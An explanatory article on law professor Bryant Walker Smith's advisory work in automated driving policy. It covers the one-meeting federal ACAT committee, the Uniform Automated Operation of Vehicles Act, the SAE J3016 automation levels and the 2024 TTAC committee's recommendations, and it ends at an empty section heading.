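# Bryant Walker Smith's advisory roles in automated driving policy

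## Smith's background and the federal automation committee that met once

Bryant Walker Smith is a law professor at the University of South Carolina who has advised public bodies on automated driving since the early 2010s. He studied civil engineering at the University of Wisconsin and worked as a transportation engineer before earning two law degrees at New York University. According to his biography at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS), he also clerked at the US Court of International Trade, held a fellowship at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, and led Stanford's programme on the legal aspects of automated driving. In 2012 he taught what the biography describes as the first law course devoted to automated driving. The Wall Street Journal (2012) included the course in a December article on odd electives, and Smith answered that a professor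 can teach torts through modern automotive class actions as well as through old English cases.

According to *Bryant Walker Smith*, a Center for Automotive Research profile from about 2017, Smith served on the federal Advisory Committee on Automation in Transportation (ACAT) while chairing a law committee of the Transportation Research Board (TRB), which organises and shares transportation research. At the same time, he was drafting model state law for the Uniform Law Commission and leading a planning group for engineering standards. ACAT, which advised the US Department of Transportation (USDOT), met for one morning in January 2017. A later USDOT committee, the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (TTAC), met four times in 2024 with Smith as vice chair.

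### How such a committee works, and who regulates what

A federal advisory committee is a group of outside members that advises a US agency, mostly in public meetings, and cannot make rules. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs these committees. According to Marchsteiner's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, the act covers committees that the President or an agency sets up or uses, if at least one member is not a federal employee, and requires transparency, balanced membership and open meetings.

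The agency first writes a charter, a short document fixing the committee's task, size and lifespan, and files it with Congress. A charter normally lasts two years. If it expires before the agency files a new one, the committee ends. A federal employee, the designated federal officer, calls and attends each meeting, approves the agenda, and may adjourn it. Members therefore cannot call a meeting themselves, which mattered a good deal for ACAT.

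The two main kinds of outside member are representatives, who speak for a company, union or other interest, and special government employees, who sit for their personal expertise alone. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Committee Management Policy and Procedures* (2026) requires special government employees to take ethics training, file a yearly financial disclosure and deliberate free of conflicts of interest. An academic like Smith would ordinarily sit as a special government employee, but USDOT's published list of ACAT members doesn't include anyone's status. The policy allows members to talk to Congress and the press only in a personal capacity.

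The subject ACAT was to advise on fits awkwardly into the American division between federal and state authority. By tradition, the federal government regulates vehicles, while the states license drivers, register cars and write traffic law. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of USDOT, sets federal vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged, without a human supervising the road. It is vehicle equipment, but it also does the driving, which the states have always regulated.

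According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), federal safety standards still mostly assume a human driver, NHTSA has finalised only one rule on automated vehicle technology, and states have taken different approaches with limited federal guidance. Congress could settle the matter through preemption, in which federal law displaces state or local law. The SELF DRIVE Act, covered in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, would override state and local bans on deploying autonomous passenger vehicles. Preemption was already under discussion in 2017, usually under the word "patchwork", and Smith has since argued against it in his own name.

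### The call for members

Anthony Foxx, President Obama's last transportation secretary, announced ACAT in October 2016, a month after his department published its first federal policy on automated vehicles. The committee's scope, set out in the U.S. Department of Transportation's formal call, *Advisory Committee on Automation in Transportation* (2016), covered cars, transit, freight, railways, aircraft navigation, drones, and innovations "not-yet-conceived". The committee was to gather information, assess the department's research and regulation, send recommendations to the Secretary, and consider whether automation would ease or worsen the difficulties of disabled and disadvantaged people.

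In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Seeks Experts for New Advisory Board on Automation* (2016), Foxx sought 15 experts from fields ranging from robotics to anthropology. Anyone could apply with a letter of support and no more than two pages of material. Officials would choose members based on expertise, stakeholder representation, availability and skill in committee work. Several people applied in the comments under Foxx's post, including a man who had driven tractor-trailers for 25 years, and staff directed them to the proper procedure. The department at first excluded anyone already serving on another federal advisory committee. On 1 November, it lifted that restriction and gave applicants more time in a second notice with the same title as the first.

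The U.S. Department of Transportation filed the *ACAT Charter* on 20 December 2016. Under the charter, the committee could have up to 25 voting members and would meet about twice a year, at an estimated annual cost of $200,000 plus the salaries and expenses of two or three staff. The Secretary could accept or reject any recommendation and withdraw a task from the committee at any time.

Foxx appointed all 25 members. The U.S. Department of Transportation published their names on 11 January 2017 in *USDOT Announces New Federal Committee on Automation* (2017), five days before the first meeting. Mary Barra, chief executive of General Motors, and Eric Garcetti, mayor of Los Angeles, were co-chairs. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who had just spent a year as USDOT's chief innovation officer, was vice chair.

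| Background | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 14 | General Motors, Waymo, Uber, Lyft, Apple, Amazon, FedEx |
| Trade associations | 2 | American Trucking Associations |
| Universities and university centres | 5 | Gerdes, Missy Cummings of Duke, Smith |
| City government | 2 | Los Angeles, Oklahoma City |
| Labour and safety organisations | 2 | AFL-CIO transport unions, National Safety Council |

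Sixteen of the 25 members came from business, and several of their companies were developing vehicles that the department would have to regulate. Smith was the only law professor. No state official or transit agency had a seat, although members spent part of their only meeting, which lasted a morning, complaining about state law. The industry weighting made the committee hard to dismiss as hostile to business, as Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies how people work with automated systems, later told reporters.

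### The morning of 16 January 2017

The committee's only recorded meeting took place at USDOT headquarters on Martin Luther King Jr. Day, four days before Donald Trump's inauguration. Gerdes opened it at 9:20 a.m., and it ended at about noon. Twenty-three members took part, five of them by telephone, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Advisory Committee on Automation in Transportation Record of Meeting* (2017). Members spent most of the meeting introducing themselves. Each gave a background and a "perspective", which the note-taker condensed into a few bullet points, so the record of Smith's contribution is a four-bullet paraphrase.

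Smith thought the committee could contribute most by finding subjects that regulators and developers were neglecting. Other members said something similar, and later that morning Gerdes told the group that its job included raising issues the government might not be thinking about.

Smith said high-profile technologies would get plenty of attention anyway, but the "less sexy" ones needed it too. His examples were simulation, validation, verification and "regulation through technology", a phrase that is not explained in the minutes. Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification, and validation means checking that the resulting system does what people need. Simulation lets engineers test the software in dangerous or rare situations without risking anyone on a road. Cummings came closest to Smith on this point. She said the main issue was how to test and evaluate technology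 that contains artificial intelligence, and that every company struggled with this.

Smith next said the committee should do more than monitor developments. It could advise the government on what public goals technology might serve, and how. The note-taker added "active, assertive role" in brackets. Garcetti had a related idea, which he called being "future guiding". Whereas Smith started from public goals, Garcetti tied his idea to helping industry partners, and he wanted government to keep a light touch in the early days.

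Smith ended by discussing trust. He acknowledged the public's "great hope and great fear" about automation and separated how to evaluate a technology from how to earn trust in it, two questions that people often confuse. He extended the second question to the companies that provide the technology and the regulators who oversee it. This was unusual at the meeting, where Rachel Holt of Uber, for instance, spoke of building consumer trust in automation itself. The minutes' closing summary of themes treats trust mostly as a matter of answering public concerns and scaling up pilots slowly, and omits the question of whether regulators deserve trust. Smith's later work on trustworthy companies develops his idea that companies, too, must earn trust.

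Smith's four bullets, by contrast, do not address the division between federal and state power, which several others raised. Garcetti wanted national standards in place of "our current patchwork approach". Gerry Murphy, a lawyer for Amazon, wanted uniform federal rules rather than a "patchwork quilt". John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, asked for a national framework, while Dean Garfield of the Information Technology Industry Council wondered how to let states experiment without creating a hodgepodge. John Krafcik, chief executive of Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, asked for a framework that was "flexible, national, voluntary".

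These requests differ because uniform federal rules would bind companies and could override state law, while a voluntary framework would bind nobody and, unless Congress also preempted the states, would leave the patchwork of state laws in place. The summary of themes obscures this difference. It repeats Krafcik's three adjectives as something that an unspecified "they" would like to see, although no other member's individual remarks contain them.

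The discussion that followed was mostly about procedure. John Augustine, the designated federal officer, told members that written recommendations were often the most effective way to reach the department, and that the department would have to respond to them. Under the charter, the Secretary could still say no. Garcetti hoped for a blueprint with measurable goals for two and five years out. Mary Gustanski of the parts supplier Delphi offered to work with Tim Kentley-Klay, head of the robotaxi start-up Zoox, on how to experiment and deploy safely.

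Most of the other comments in this part of the minutes are unattributed. There is no basis for crediting any of these to Smith, though some, such as a warning about default choices and the consequences of getting them wrong, are things a law professor might say.

After three public comments, Gerdes closed the meeting with a list of things to do, beginning with a sub-group on safety. The minutes contain no vote or recommendation.

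### Dormancy and termination

Barra and Garcetti had both said they looked forward to working with the next secretary, but no second meeting followed. In July 2017 the department told reporters it was "still reviewing its options" for the committee, a comment The Drive repeated in *U.S. Government's Self-Driving Car Council Falling Apart Under Trump Administration, Report Says*. By August Zimmer had resigned and Waymo believed the committee was inactive. In Transport Topics' *Autonomous Transportation Committee Stalls Under Trump*, Cummings called the January session a "meet and greet" and said she would have expected Trump to love a committee with so many industry members. The members could do little, since only the designated federal officer could call a meeting.

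The termination became public in August 2019, when USDOT confirmed to The Verge that it had ended ACAT "earlier this year". The committee's charter, filed on 20 December 2016, was good for two years unless renewed, and none of the accounts mentions a renewal. If there was none, ACAT's legal authority ran out on 20 December 2018. The department's written justification relies on AV 3.0, the third version of its automated vehicle policy, released in October 2018, so officials cannot have finished writing it before that autumn. They probably decided around the end of 2018 not to renew the committee, then completed the paperwork and updated the website in 2019. The press release announcing the members disappeared around April. Members might easily have thought they were still appointed, because the government's committee database listed their terms as running to January 2021.

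One of the two reasons USDOT gave was cost. A spokesperson told The Verge that such committees can cost around $200,000 a year, but ACAT had cost $41,244, including $1,244 for travel. The department was not economising on committees generally either. It spent more than $16 million on advisory committee meetings in 2018, over three times the usual annual figure, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Checking In on USDOT Advisory Committees*. Trump's executive order telling agencies to cut at least a third of their non-statutory committees came in June 2019, too late to explain this decision.

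The other reason was that the department was already consulting stakeholders through AV 3.0 and could get broad feedback without a committee. This reason has some merit. While preparing the policy, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2018) invited the public to a meeting at its headquarters, which was webcast live and included time for oral remarks. It also told The Verge that it preferred to issue public notices and take comments on possible rules. But commenters address the department separately, while committee members have to debate each other in public and try to agree, and Augustine had told ACAT's members that the department would then have to respond to them.

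A change of administration seems the simpler explanation. The Eno Center for Transportation's *DOT Releases Version 3.0 of Autonomous Vehicle Guidance* describes how AV 3.0 also set aside another of Foxx's late initiatives, the ten official proving grounds for automated vehicles. Henry Claypool, a disability policy specialist on the committee, told The Verge that he had expected the group to be hard to justify to the White House budget office and that he did not mind the department dealing with companies directly.

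Nobody had told Gerdes, the vice chair, that the committee no longer existed. Robin Chase, the co-founder of Zipcar, had heard nothing since the first meeting, and the offices of Apple's Lisa Jackson and the retired airline captain Chesley Sullenberger confirmed that they had not heard either. Jack Weekes of State Farm had learned of it informally from a former committee official, and Chris Spear of the truckers' association already knew. Smith did not complain about the decision in his brief comment to The Verge, saying, "Advisory committees are helpful for candor, credibility, and collaboration within a transparent structure." The article does not say whether anyone had told him.

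## The Transportation Research Board, model state law and the levels of driving automation

While ACAT waited for a second meeting, Smith was working on automated driving with TRB, the Uniform Law Commission and SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards. These three bodies didn't need the Secretary's permission to meet. What they write isn't binding, but legislatures and agencies can copy it.

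### The technology law committee at TRB

TRB's standing committees are groups of volunteers who plan conference sessions, review papers submitted for TRB's annual meeting and write research needs statements, which describe questions worth studying in the hope that an agency will pay for the study. Four subcommittees help the committee on information systems with this work, according to the AED30 Committee's *Welcome to AED30 website*. A standing committee cannot make rules, and agencies are not required to respond to it.

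The Emerging Technology Law Committee, which Smith chaired, was one of seven law committees that the Transportation Research Board (TRB) listed in January 2025. It covered liability, procurement, data rights, public access to information, and the legal powers that public bodies need to use new technology. The Center for Automotive Research profile lists Smith as chair around 2017, but the dates of his term and the sessions the committee sponsored under him are poorly documented. Smith's *Publications* lists an article from a 2014 issue of TR News, TRB's magazine, in which he and four colleagues proposed ten research areas to follow, drawing on a conference they had organised at Stanford. Standing committees do similar work, but nothing connects the article to this committee.

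The Transportation Research Board's *Standing Committee on Emerging Technology Law (AJL40)* (2024), a later agenda, gives a better idea of the committee's ordinary business. Members met for ninety minutes over lunch in July 2024, when Ellen Partridge of the Shared-Use Mobility Center was chair. They had sponsored two workshop sessions, one on autonomous ships and freight trains and the other on privacy. The agenda set aside twenty minutes for legal problems members were working on and twenty for topics for the next annual meeting. It also included a recent session on who pays when an automated vehicle crashes.

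The committee was scheduled to meet under its old name in January 2025. That August, Varnum's *Sara Bennett Appointed to Transportation Research Board Standing Committee* (2025) announced that Bennett, a former NHTSA lawyer, had joined a TRB committee on "Developments and Advancements in Transportation Technology Law". This is probably the same committee renamed, because the National Academies' *Standing Technical Committee on Developments and Advancements in Transportation Technology Law (AQL14)* lists it beside committees on environmental and public transportation law whose names also look like rewordings of old ones. But no announcement confirms this, and the National Academies membership list shows no member employed by the University of South Carolina.

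### How a company becomes a driver

The Uniform Law Commission has more than 350 volunteer commissioners, all lawyers appointed by state governments. ATPRC's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2021), an analysis by a University of Alabama research centre, explains that the commission's drafts have no force until a state adopts them. The commission's best-known work, the Uniform Commercial Code, is law in some form in every state.

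Smith was the reporter for the Uniform Law Commission's committee on highly automated vehicles, which made him the specialist responsible for writing the drafts and background memos. The commissioners decide what goes into the final text, so the resulting act is the commission's rather than his. The *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), which the commission approved in Anchorage that July, lists Smith under "other participants", separately from the committee that Thomas Buiteweg of Michigan chaired.

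Its central idea resembles one of Smith's, though. His *Model State Automated Driving Law*, from about 2017, already had an "automated driving provider", a person or company that vouches for a vehicle's automated operation when someone registers it. Others had similar ideas. The commission's notes mention California and Ohio rules for testing and Australian and English proposals for an "automated driving system entity".

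Early on, the committee considered writing a separate legal framework for automated vehicles, or adopting and amending a model code for all vehicles. It found both options impractical and wrote an act that fits into a state's existing vehicle code. The act covers vehicles in use by the public, but not testing, remote driving or features that only assist a human driver.

A company can qualify as a provider if it has taken a substantial part in developing an ADS, has submitted a safety self-assessment for the system to NHTSA, or is on NHTSA's register of vehicle and equipment manufacturers. It must then declare to the state's motor vehicle agency, under penalty of perjury, that it qualifies, that it can carry out a provider's responsibilities, and that "sufficient evidence" shows each vehicle's system can comply with the state's traffic rules. It must also appoint the agency to receive legal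 papers on its behalf, which makes the company easier to sue.

The act does not define "sufficient evidence", and the company may not have to submit any when it makes the declaration. But the agency can ask for it later, investigate at the company's expense and withdraw recognition at any time, with the burden of proof on the company. This approach places a fair amount of trust in companies, and it depends on the agency having enough staff and expertise to use those powers.

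The provider next notifies the agency which vehicles it will take responsibility for, and only then can their owners register them. The owner may be the provider itself, as with a robotaxi company, or a private buyer. Becoming a provider is voluntary, but a manufacturer would have trouble selling its automated cars if neither it nor another company took responsibility for them, because buyers could not legally use them on public roads.

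Once the vehicle is registered, the provider is its "exclusive driver" whenever the ADS is driving. The provider does not need a driving licence, and neither does a passenger, as long as the system drives the whole trip and can bring the car to a safe stop by itself.

### A robotaxi runs a red light

Suppose a robotaxi with one passenger runs a red light in a state that has enacted the act. The company that is the provider, not the passenger, counts as the driver and gets the ticket, even if the passenger is sitting behind the steering wheel.

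The company must take reasonable steps to comply with traffic rules, and it is responsible for any violation that still occurs. Good testing would help it show that it had taken reasonable steps, but it would still get the ticket. If the company had known that its cameras misread signals in low sun and sent the cars out anyway, the agency could withdraw its recognition of the company and suspend the cars' registrations, though it could still issue temporary registrations so that people could drive them. The act doesn't specify how heavily to punish a violation, and a fine meant for an individual would have little effect on a large company, so the threat to its registrations matters more.

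The committee's comments address harder versions of this case. If the software had failed just before the light, the company would still be the driver, because under the act only a human can end automated operation. If a person in the car reasonably took over to avoid a crash the system was about to cause, a court might treat the company as the driver until the danger had passed. If the robotaxi came from a state without a similar law, the police would have to use ordinary definitions of a driver, which might cover the passenger, the owner or the manufacturer. Anyone hurt could still sue under other law, which the act leaves in place.

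### Objections and adoption

In 2015, when the commission was still studying the subject and had not begun drafting, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed basing state law on numbered levels of automation. It argued that a software update could move a car from one level to another, and that state law could conflict with later NHTSA rules. The final act partly addresses the concern about updates by requiring an owner whose ordinary car becomes automated to register it again before using the new system.

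Just after the commission published the act, CEI's *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* called it a major improvement but advised states not to adopt it yet. CEI thought the test for providers would effectively prevent a rental company from running a fleet of automated cars it had bought from someone else. This seems overstated, because a rental company could own and register the cars while their manufacturer acted as provider. But the company would depend on the manufacturer, which could later withdraw its designation and leave the company with cars it couldn't register.

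The act doesn't stop cities from writing their own rules for automated vehicles, which was CEI's other complaint. CEI supposed that the commission had avoided the subject because it was contentious.

In Washington State, two legislators introduced the act as a bill at the commission's request, according to the Washington State House of Representatives Office of Program Research's *Bill Analysis* (2020). A safety subcommittee advising the Washington State Transportation Commission called the act a good general framework, but said it lacked many details important for safety and saw no urgent need to regulate deployment. Another commenter pointed out to the Washington State Transportation Commission that the act defines a "minimal-risk condition", roughly a safe stop, but never requires a vehicle to be able to reach one. This criticism is fair, because the act uses the term only to help decide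 whether a passenger needs a licence.

There is no reliable published count of the states that have enacted the act, and the number may well be zero. Six years after the commission approved the uniform text, states were still adding to the "patchwork" of laws that ACAT's members had complained about. Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules in place* (2025) reported that legislators in 25 states introduced 67 bills on autonomous vehicles that year, and Arizona, Louisiana, Montana, Nevada and the District of Columbia enacted legislation.

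### The company as driver, in Congress and at the United Nations

Smith has continued to use the idea without waiting for states to adopt the act. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, written after a Senate hearing, Smith (2026) told three senators that automated vehicles are "operated by the companies that develop and deploy them". He wrote that these companies act partly through machines and partly through people, including the remote staff who communicate with vehicles, passengers and emergency crews.

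This goes further than the act, under which a company becomes the driver by declaring itself a provider and designating a vehicle. In Smith's 2026 version, a company is the driver because of what it does, whether or not it has made a declaration. He also asked whether a bill then before the House would prevent states from requiring companies to hold the equivalent of a driving licence. The act's declaration is similar enough to such a licence that the answer could matter to any state considering the act.

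Two international road traffic conventions, from 1949 and 1968, require vehicles to have a driver who can control them. Smith (2020), in *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, described how countries disagreed about applying this requirement to automated driving at the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, the UN body that administers both treaties. On one reading, only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as a driver. On another, a human who only chooses the destination or tells the vehicle to stop also counts. Some countries thought the requirement didn't apply to automated driving.

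By 2020 the forum had a tentative compromise, an amendment to the 1968 convention that would treat the requirement as met if an automated vehicle complied with the relevant technical and traffic rules. Countries could accept the amendment without agreeing on what the original wording meant. Smith gave a different answer at the end of the essay, writing that automated vehicles "will be driven by their companies".

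The Stanford CIS biography says Smith advises the United Nations but gives no details. The only specific contribution in his own list is a May 2022 paper, written for a drafting effort within the forum, on the safety problems that an international legal instrument might address.

### SAE J3016 and its six levels

Much of the vocabulary in these debates comes from J3016, SAE's standard for describing driving automation. Smith coauthored its levels of automation, according to Stanford CIS, and was chairing a planning task force for SAE's committee on automated vehicle standards around 2017. No public account distinguishes his contribution to J3016 from his coauthors' contributions.

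The standard starts from the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle visible to others with lights and signals. It does not include choosing where to go. The levels depend on how much of this task the system performs, who takes over when the system can't continue, and whether it works everywhere.

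| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | When the system can't continue | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Shared: the system does one | Human | Human | Limited conditions |
| 2: Partial | System | Human | Human | Limited conditions |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | Human, on request | Limited conditions |
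| 4: High | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5: Full | System | System | System | Everywhere |

The most important legal boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car can steer and brake for hours, but its driver must watch the road the whole time. A system at Level 3 or above is an automated driving system (ADS). The label depends on what the developer says the system can do, not on how well the system does it, so a system that fails still counts as an ADS. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rules for automated driving by building a system that works badly.

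The uniform act applies to Levels 3 to 5, according to the Uniform Law Commission's two-page summary, *The Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act (2019)*. The act's definitions borrow J3016's descriptions of the driving task but don't mention levels. Utah's legislators did use the level numbers. The Utah Code's *Autonomous Vehicles* chapter defines an ADS as a Level 3, 4 or 5 system, and the Utah Legislature's *HB0101* (2019) includes a Level 4 or 5 system in its definition of a ride-hailing driver when the vehicle is operating driverless. In that case the software is the driver, whereas under the uniform act it would be the company.

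One serious criticism of using the levels in law is that real vehicles don't always fit them. Smith (2019) illustrated this in a quiz for a talk in Ottawa. He described an automated vehicle that comes upon a crash and stops in its lane until someone at a monitoring centre sketches a path, which the vehicle then follows using its own sensors. He asked whether this is Level 3 or Level 4, and whether there is a remote driver.

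The system is arguably Level 4, because the vehicle stops by itself and does all the steering and braking afterwards, but it could also be considered Level 3, because it needs a human to go any further. The classification depends largely on whether stopping in a traffic lane is safe enough to count as a minimal-risk condition, which J3016 does not specify. In Utah, the classification could determine whether the system qualifies as a ride-hailing driver.

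A law can use J3016's definitions without treating Levels 3 and 4 differently. Under the uniform act, the provider would be the driver of the vehicle in Smith's quiz at either level, unless the person at the monitoring centre was driving it remotely. The act doesn't cover remote driving, but Smith's 2026 account would, since it treats a company's remote staff as its agents.

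## How the 2024 transportation committee reached its recommendations

Seven years after ACAT's only meeting, Smith was vice chair of a USDOT committee that finished its work, the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (TTAC). Its charter came up for renewal in July 2024, and charters normally last two years, so USDOT probably set up the committee in 2022. The department's *Notice of the establishment of the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (TTAC)* gives no reason beyond the Secretary's view that the committee was necessary and in the public interest. The members did not meet until January 2024, when most of the first charter's term had probably passed.

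Under the US Department of Transportation's *Charter for the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee* (2024), the Secretary gives the committee tasks on transportation innovation, and the members advise the Secretary on them. The department's *Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee Members* lists thirty names.

| Background | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 8 | Waymo, Aurora, Via, Hewlett Packard Enterprise |
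| Universities and research institutes | 7 | Smith, Bryan Reimer of MIT, Steven Shladover of Berkeley |
| State, territorial and city government | 6 | Phoenix, Pittsburgh, California's motor vehicle department |
| Safety, consumer, privacy and disability groups | 5 | Consumer Reports, Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund |
| Trade associations | 2 | Alliance for Automotive Innovation |
| Labour | 2 | Teamsters, AFL-CIO transport unions |

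Business representatives held 10 of the 30 seats, compared with 16 of 25 on ACAT in 2017. The committee also included a state regulator and a city transportation agency, while ACAT had neither. Kate Gallego, the mayor of Phoenix, chaired the committee. Smith and the six other researchers were special government employees.

### Four topics and nearly a hundred meetings

The Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (TTAC) first met on 18 January 2024 at USDOT headquarters. Pete Buttigieg, President Biden's transportation secretary, visited and told members that cutting road deaths by one per cent would save about 400 lives a year, according to the minutes (TTAC, 2024). His staff had prepared three topics: what state and local governments needed as automated vehicles went into service, how automated driving would affect workers, and how AI would affect transportation. The AI topic came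 from an executive order of October 2023, which had directed the Secretary to get the committee's advice on it.

In his opening remarks, Smith raised enforcement technology and the power it could give governments and companies. Later, after other members questioned whether AI should make life-and-death decisions, he pointed out that humans are unpredictable too and can do irreparable harm. He thought the committee couldn't discuss what states and cities needed without discussing whether the federal government was doing its own job on safety. At the day's end, he told members that their core task was to produce "actionable recommendations" about what USDOT itself should do.

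USDOT's questions about automated driving filled more than a page. The committee then narrowed them to data, first responders and the workforce so that it could finish something substantial in 2024. It also rewrote the AI assignment to cover benefits as well as risks. Although its vice chair was a law professor, the committee declined to answer a question about how foreign standards might fit with American statutes because it considered legal analysis beyond its competence.

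USDOT added a topic on using technology to deliver road and transit projects faster, and the members added one on safety innovations that were "emerging, overlooked, and underleveraged". The members' topic resembles Smith's 2017 advice to ACAT to look for neglected subjects. Smith presented it at the second meeting, on 13 June, and polled the members on adopting it, but the minutes do not credit any individual with proposing it.

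Subcommittees did most of the work. The automated driving and AI groups met every week, and the AI group assigned its members homework. Smith was the only member on all four subcommittees. By his count, TTAC and its subcommittees held nearly 100 meetings during the year.

The June minutes of the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (2024) give the best account of one subcommittee's work. Thomas Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, had organised three panels with fire departments, police forces and researchers, mostly from places where driverless cars were operating or soon would be. Panellists described cars that blocked ambulances, drove over fire hoses and ignored cones and flares. One firefighter had climbed into a driverless car to move it away from an emergency.

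Raj Rajkumar, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, asked whether a phone number on the outside of the car would help. Dwiggins said nobody has time to phone a company in the first ten minutes of an emergency. His panels wanted to speak to the company's remote staff from outside the car and to see at a glance whether the car was driving itself.

Smith's main point in June was that agencies could analyse and publish the data they already had sooner than they could collect new data. Shladover, who led the data group, answered that his group had already discussed how to publish data and make it useful to the public. The final report recommends faster publication, but Smith was evidently not the only one who wanted it. On project delivery, Smith suggested asking the people who run projects what gets in their way.

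The members discussed drafts at a third meeting in October and spent the next two months revising them.

### The December votes and the enforcement amendment

Smith ran the voting on 13 December 2024. He took the members through the report chapter by chapter, asked for objections, called for a show of hands and reminded them that anyone absent could vote by email until 17 December. The December minutes record an argument over traffic enforcement that shows how he handled a late change (Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee, 2024).

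The safety subcommittee had recommended high-visibility enforcement, which is conspicuous policing meant to deter speeding, drunk driving and inattention. Nat Beuse, the chief safety officer of the self-driving truck company Aurora, was surprised that the draft did not recommend automated enforcement, such as speed cameras. He thought cameras could avoid some of the unfairness of ordinary traffic policing. Laura Chace of ITS America, a trade association for transportation technology, replied that the subcommittee had wanted to support technology broadly without singling out one kind.

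Other members described difficulties with cameras. Pittsburgh was not allowed to use them, and San Francisco had been working to get permission. Triny Willerton, a road safety campaigner who had helped introduce them in Colorado, said doing so fairly had been hard, but she wanted the report to name them as a helpful tool. Chace proposed adding "including automated enforcement", and Smith typed the change into the document on the shared screen.

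He then held what he called a formal but not final vote on that recommendation, and every hand went up. David Quinalty of Waymo asked for a reference to responsible use, and nobody objected. When Rajkumar wanted a definition of "research", Smith postponed the question until after the break. Chace came back with a footnote, Smith checked again for objections, and the members present adopted the chapter unanimously.

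The amendment was modest. In the final text, the committee advises USDOT to review, update and publicise its research on which tools work, "such as automated enforcement", and on how communities can use them responsibly. It does not advise USDOT to promote cameras, which Smith favoured in his signed comment. But he got agreement in one morning on a subject that had divided the subcommittee, mainly by having members settle the exact wording before voting.

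Automated enforcement came up again during the AI chapter. Gallego thought the committee's position was unclear and worried that calling cameras "surveillance" would alarm people. Smith distinguished technologies with a trivial privacy risk from those that are especially invasive. Jim Burg, who runs a trucking company, wanted automated enforcement to expire after ten years unless someone could prove that it helped, but Willerton said the proof already existed. The members left the wording alone after Reimer called it a "very hard-fought compromise".

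### The AI chapter and its critics

The Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (2024) made sixty recommendations on AI in its 99-page report. It advised USDOT to prepare itself for AI, build a trustworthy culture, pursue the benefits and manage the risks. Its more specific recommendations include an office that monitors AI risks, a standing advisory committee on AI, and channels through which whistleblowers can report harm early. The committee also recommended that USDOT test AI "shadows" of its own work, in which a tool analyses the same data as the staff so that officials can compare the results.

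The committee thought trust has to be "continually earned over time", so it also advised USDOT to publish its own failures with AI. Smith had told ACAT much the same about regulators in 2017. The advice is the committee's. Smith may have written this passage, but the report does not identify who drafted it.

Members disagreed most about the chapter's tone. Chace, presenting the chapter for the absent subcommittee leaders, said there were strong opinions about the overall approach and that consensus had been very difficult to reach. Since October the subcommittee had rewritten the preface and added material on economic competitiveness throughout. John Bozzella, who leads the carmakers' Alliance for Automotive Innovation, warned that the United States could lose its edge by being too cautious. Rajkumar still found the preface negative and wanted it to start with what members agreed on. Cole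 Scandaglia of the Teamsters worried about reopening language that the subcommittee had already debated at length.

Everyone present voted for the chapter except Beuse, who abstained, and the minutes don't record why. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, voted against it. She probably voted by email, since Quinalty had represented her at the meeting. In a signed comment she praised some of the ideas but said she "could not support the totality of the AI chapter", which she thought needed more time. She particularly objected to prejudging the AI in automated vehicles as higher risk, since USDOT already regulated them and Waymo's data suggested its cars were making roads safer.

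The chapter does suggest that USDOT might take the lead on "high-risk applications of AI in the physical world", though a question mark follows the phrase and the passage doesn't name automated vehicles. Mawakana's complaint about time is easier to accept. The members themselves called part of the chapter a work in progress and did not rank their sixty recommendations. When Shladover asked for an elevator pitch for senior officials, Chace replied that there was no easy way to condense 35 pages. This was a weakness in a document that USDOT's new leadership would inherit five weeks later.

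### Comparable data, fire crews and jobs

The nine problem statements and 13 recommendations mentioned in the December presentation of the automated driving chapter come only from the data section. The section on first responders has four more problem statements and one recommended workplan. The workforce section has five more problem statements, 18 numbered recommendations, and a proposal for a broad training and development initiative.

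Much of the data advice concerns how to compare the safety of automated and human driving fairly. Researchers need the number of crashes and miles driven for each, under similar conditions. A robotaxi fleet may use new cars on city streets in good weather, while national figures include old cars, country roads and ice. The committee advised USDOT to break down its figures for human driving by county, type of road and type of vehicle, so that researchers could match them to a particular fleet. It also wanted independent experts to help choose the methods, because there was no consensus on the best ones.

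NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance systems. It does not require them to report mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from those reports alone. TTAC advised NHTSA to keep the order and promptly ask the public how to improve it. The committee said NHTSA should consider whether to add or drop categories of data, separate the requirements for automated driving from those for driver assistance, and reconsider how much it redacts. It also recommended that NHTSA publish regular analyses.

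In June, Bozzella suggested changing the order through formal rulemaking. Shladover preferred a request for information, a public call for comments, because it would be faster. The final advice follows Shladover's approach and suggests that NHTSA consider requiring mileage data, without telling it to do so. Mawakana, who was proud of this chapter, welcomed that suggestion.

For first responders, the committee wanted USDOT to write a workplan with companies, fire departments and police. The plan would explore how to measure bad encounters, how crews could tell what a car was about to do, how they could talk to its remote staff, and how they could mark off an emergency scene electronically so that cars stayed away. Dwiggins's panels wanted voice links and status lights on the cars, but the committee asked USDOT only to study them.

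In the workforce section, the committee recommends research before policy. It says USDOT should consider updating its 2021 study of automation in trucking and buses to look at wages, job quality and whether companies are sending jobs abroad. USDOT might also examine whether companies are directing employees to train the systems meant to replace them. Applicants for some grants would have to submit workforce data, and several federal departments would work together on retraining.

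### Dead traffic signals in San Francisco

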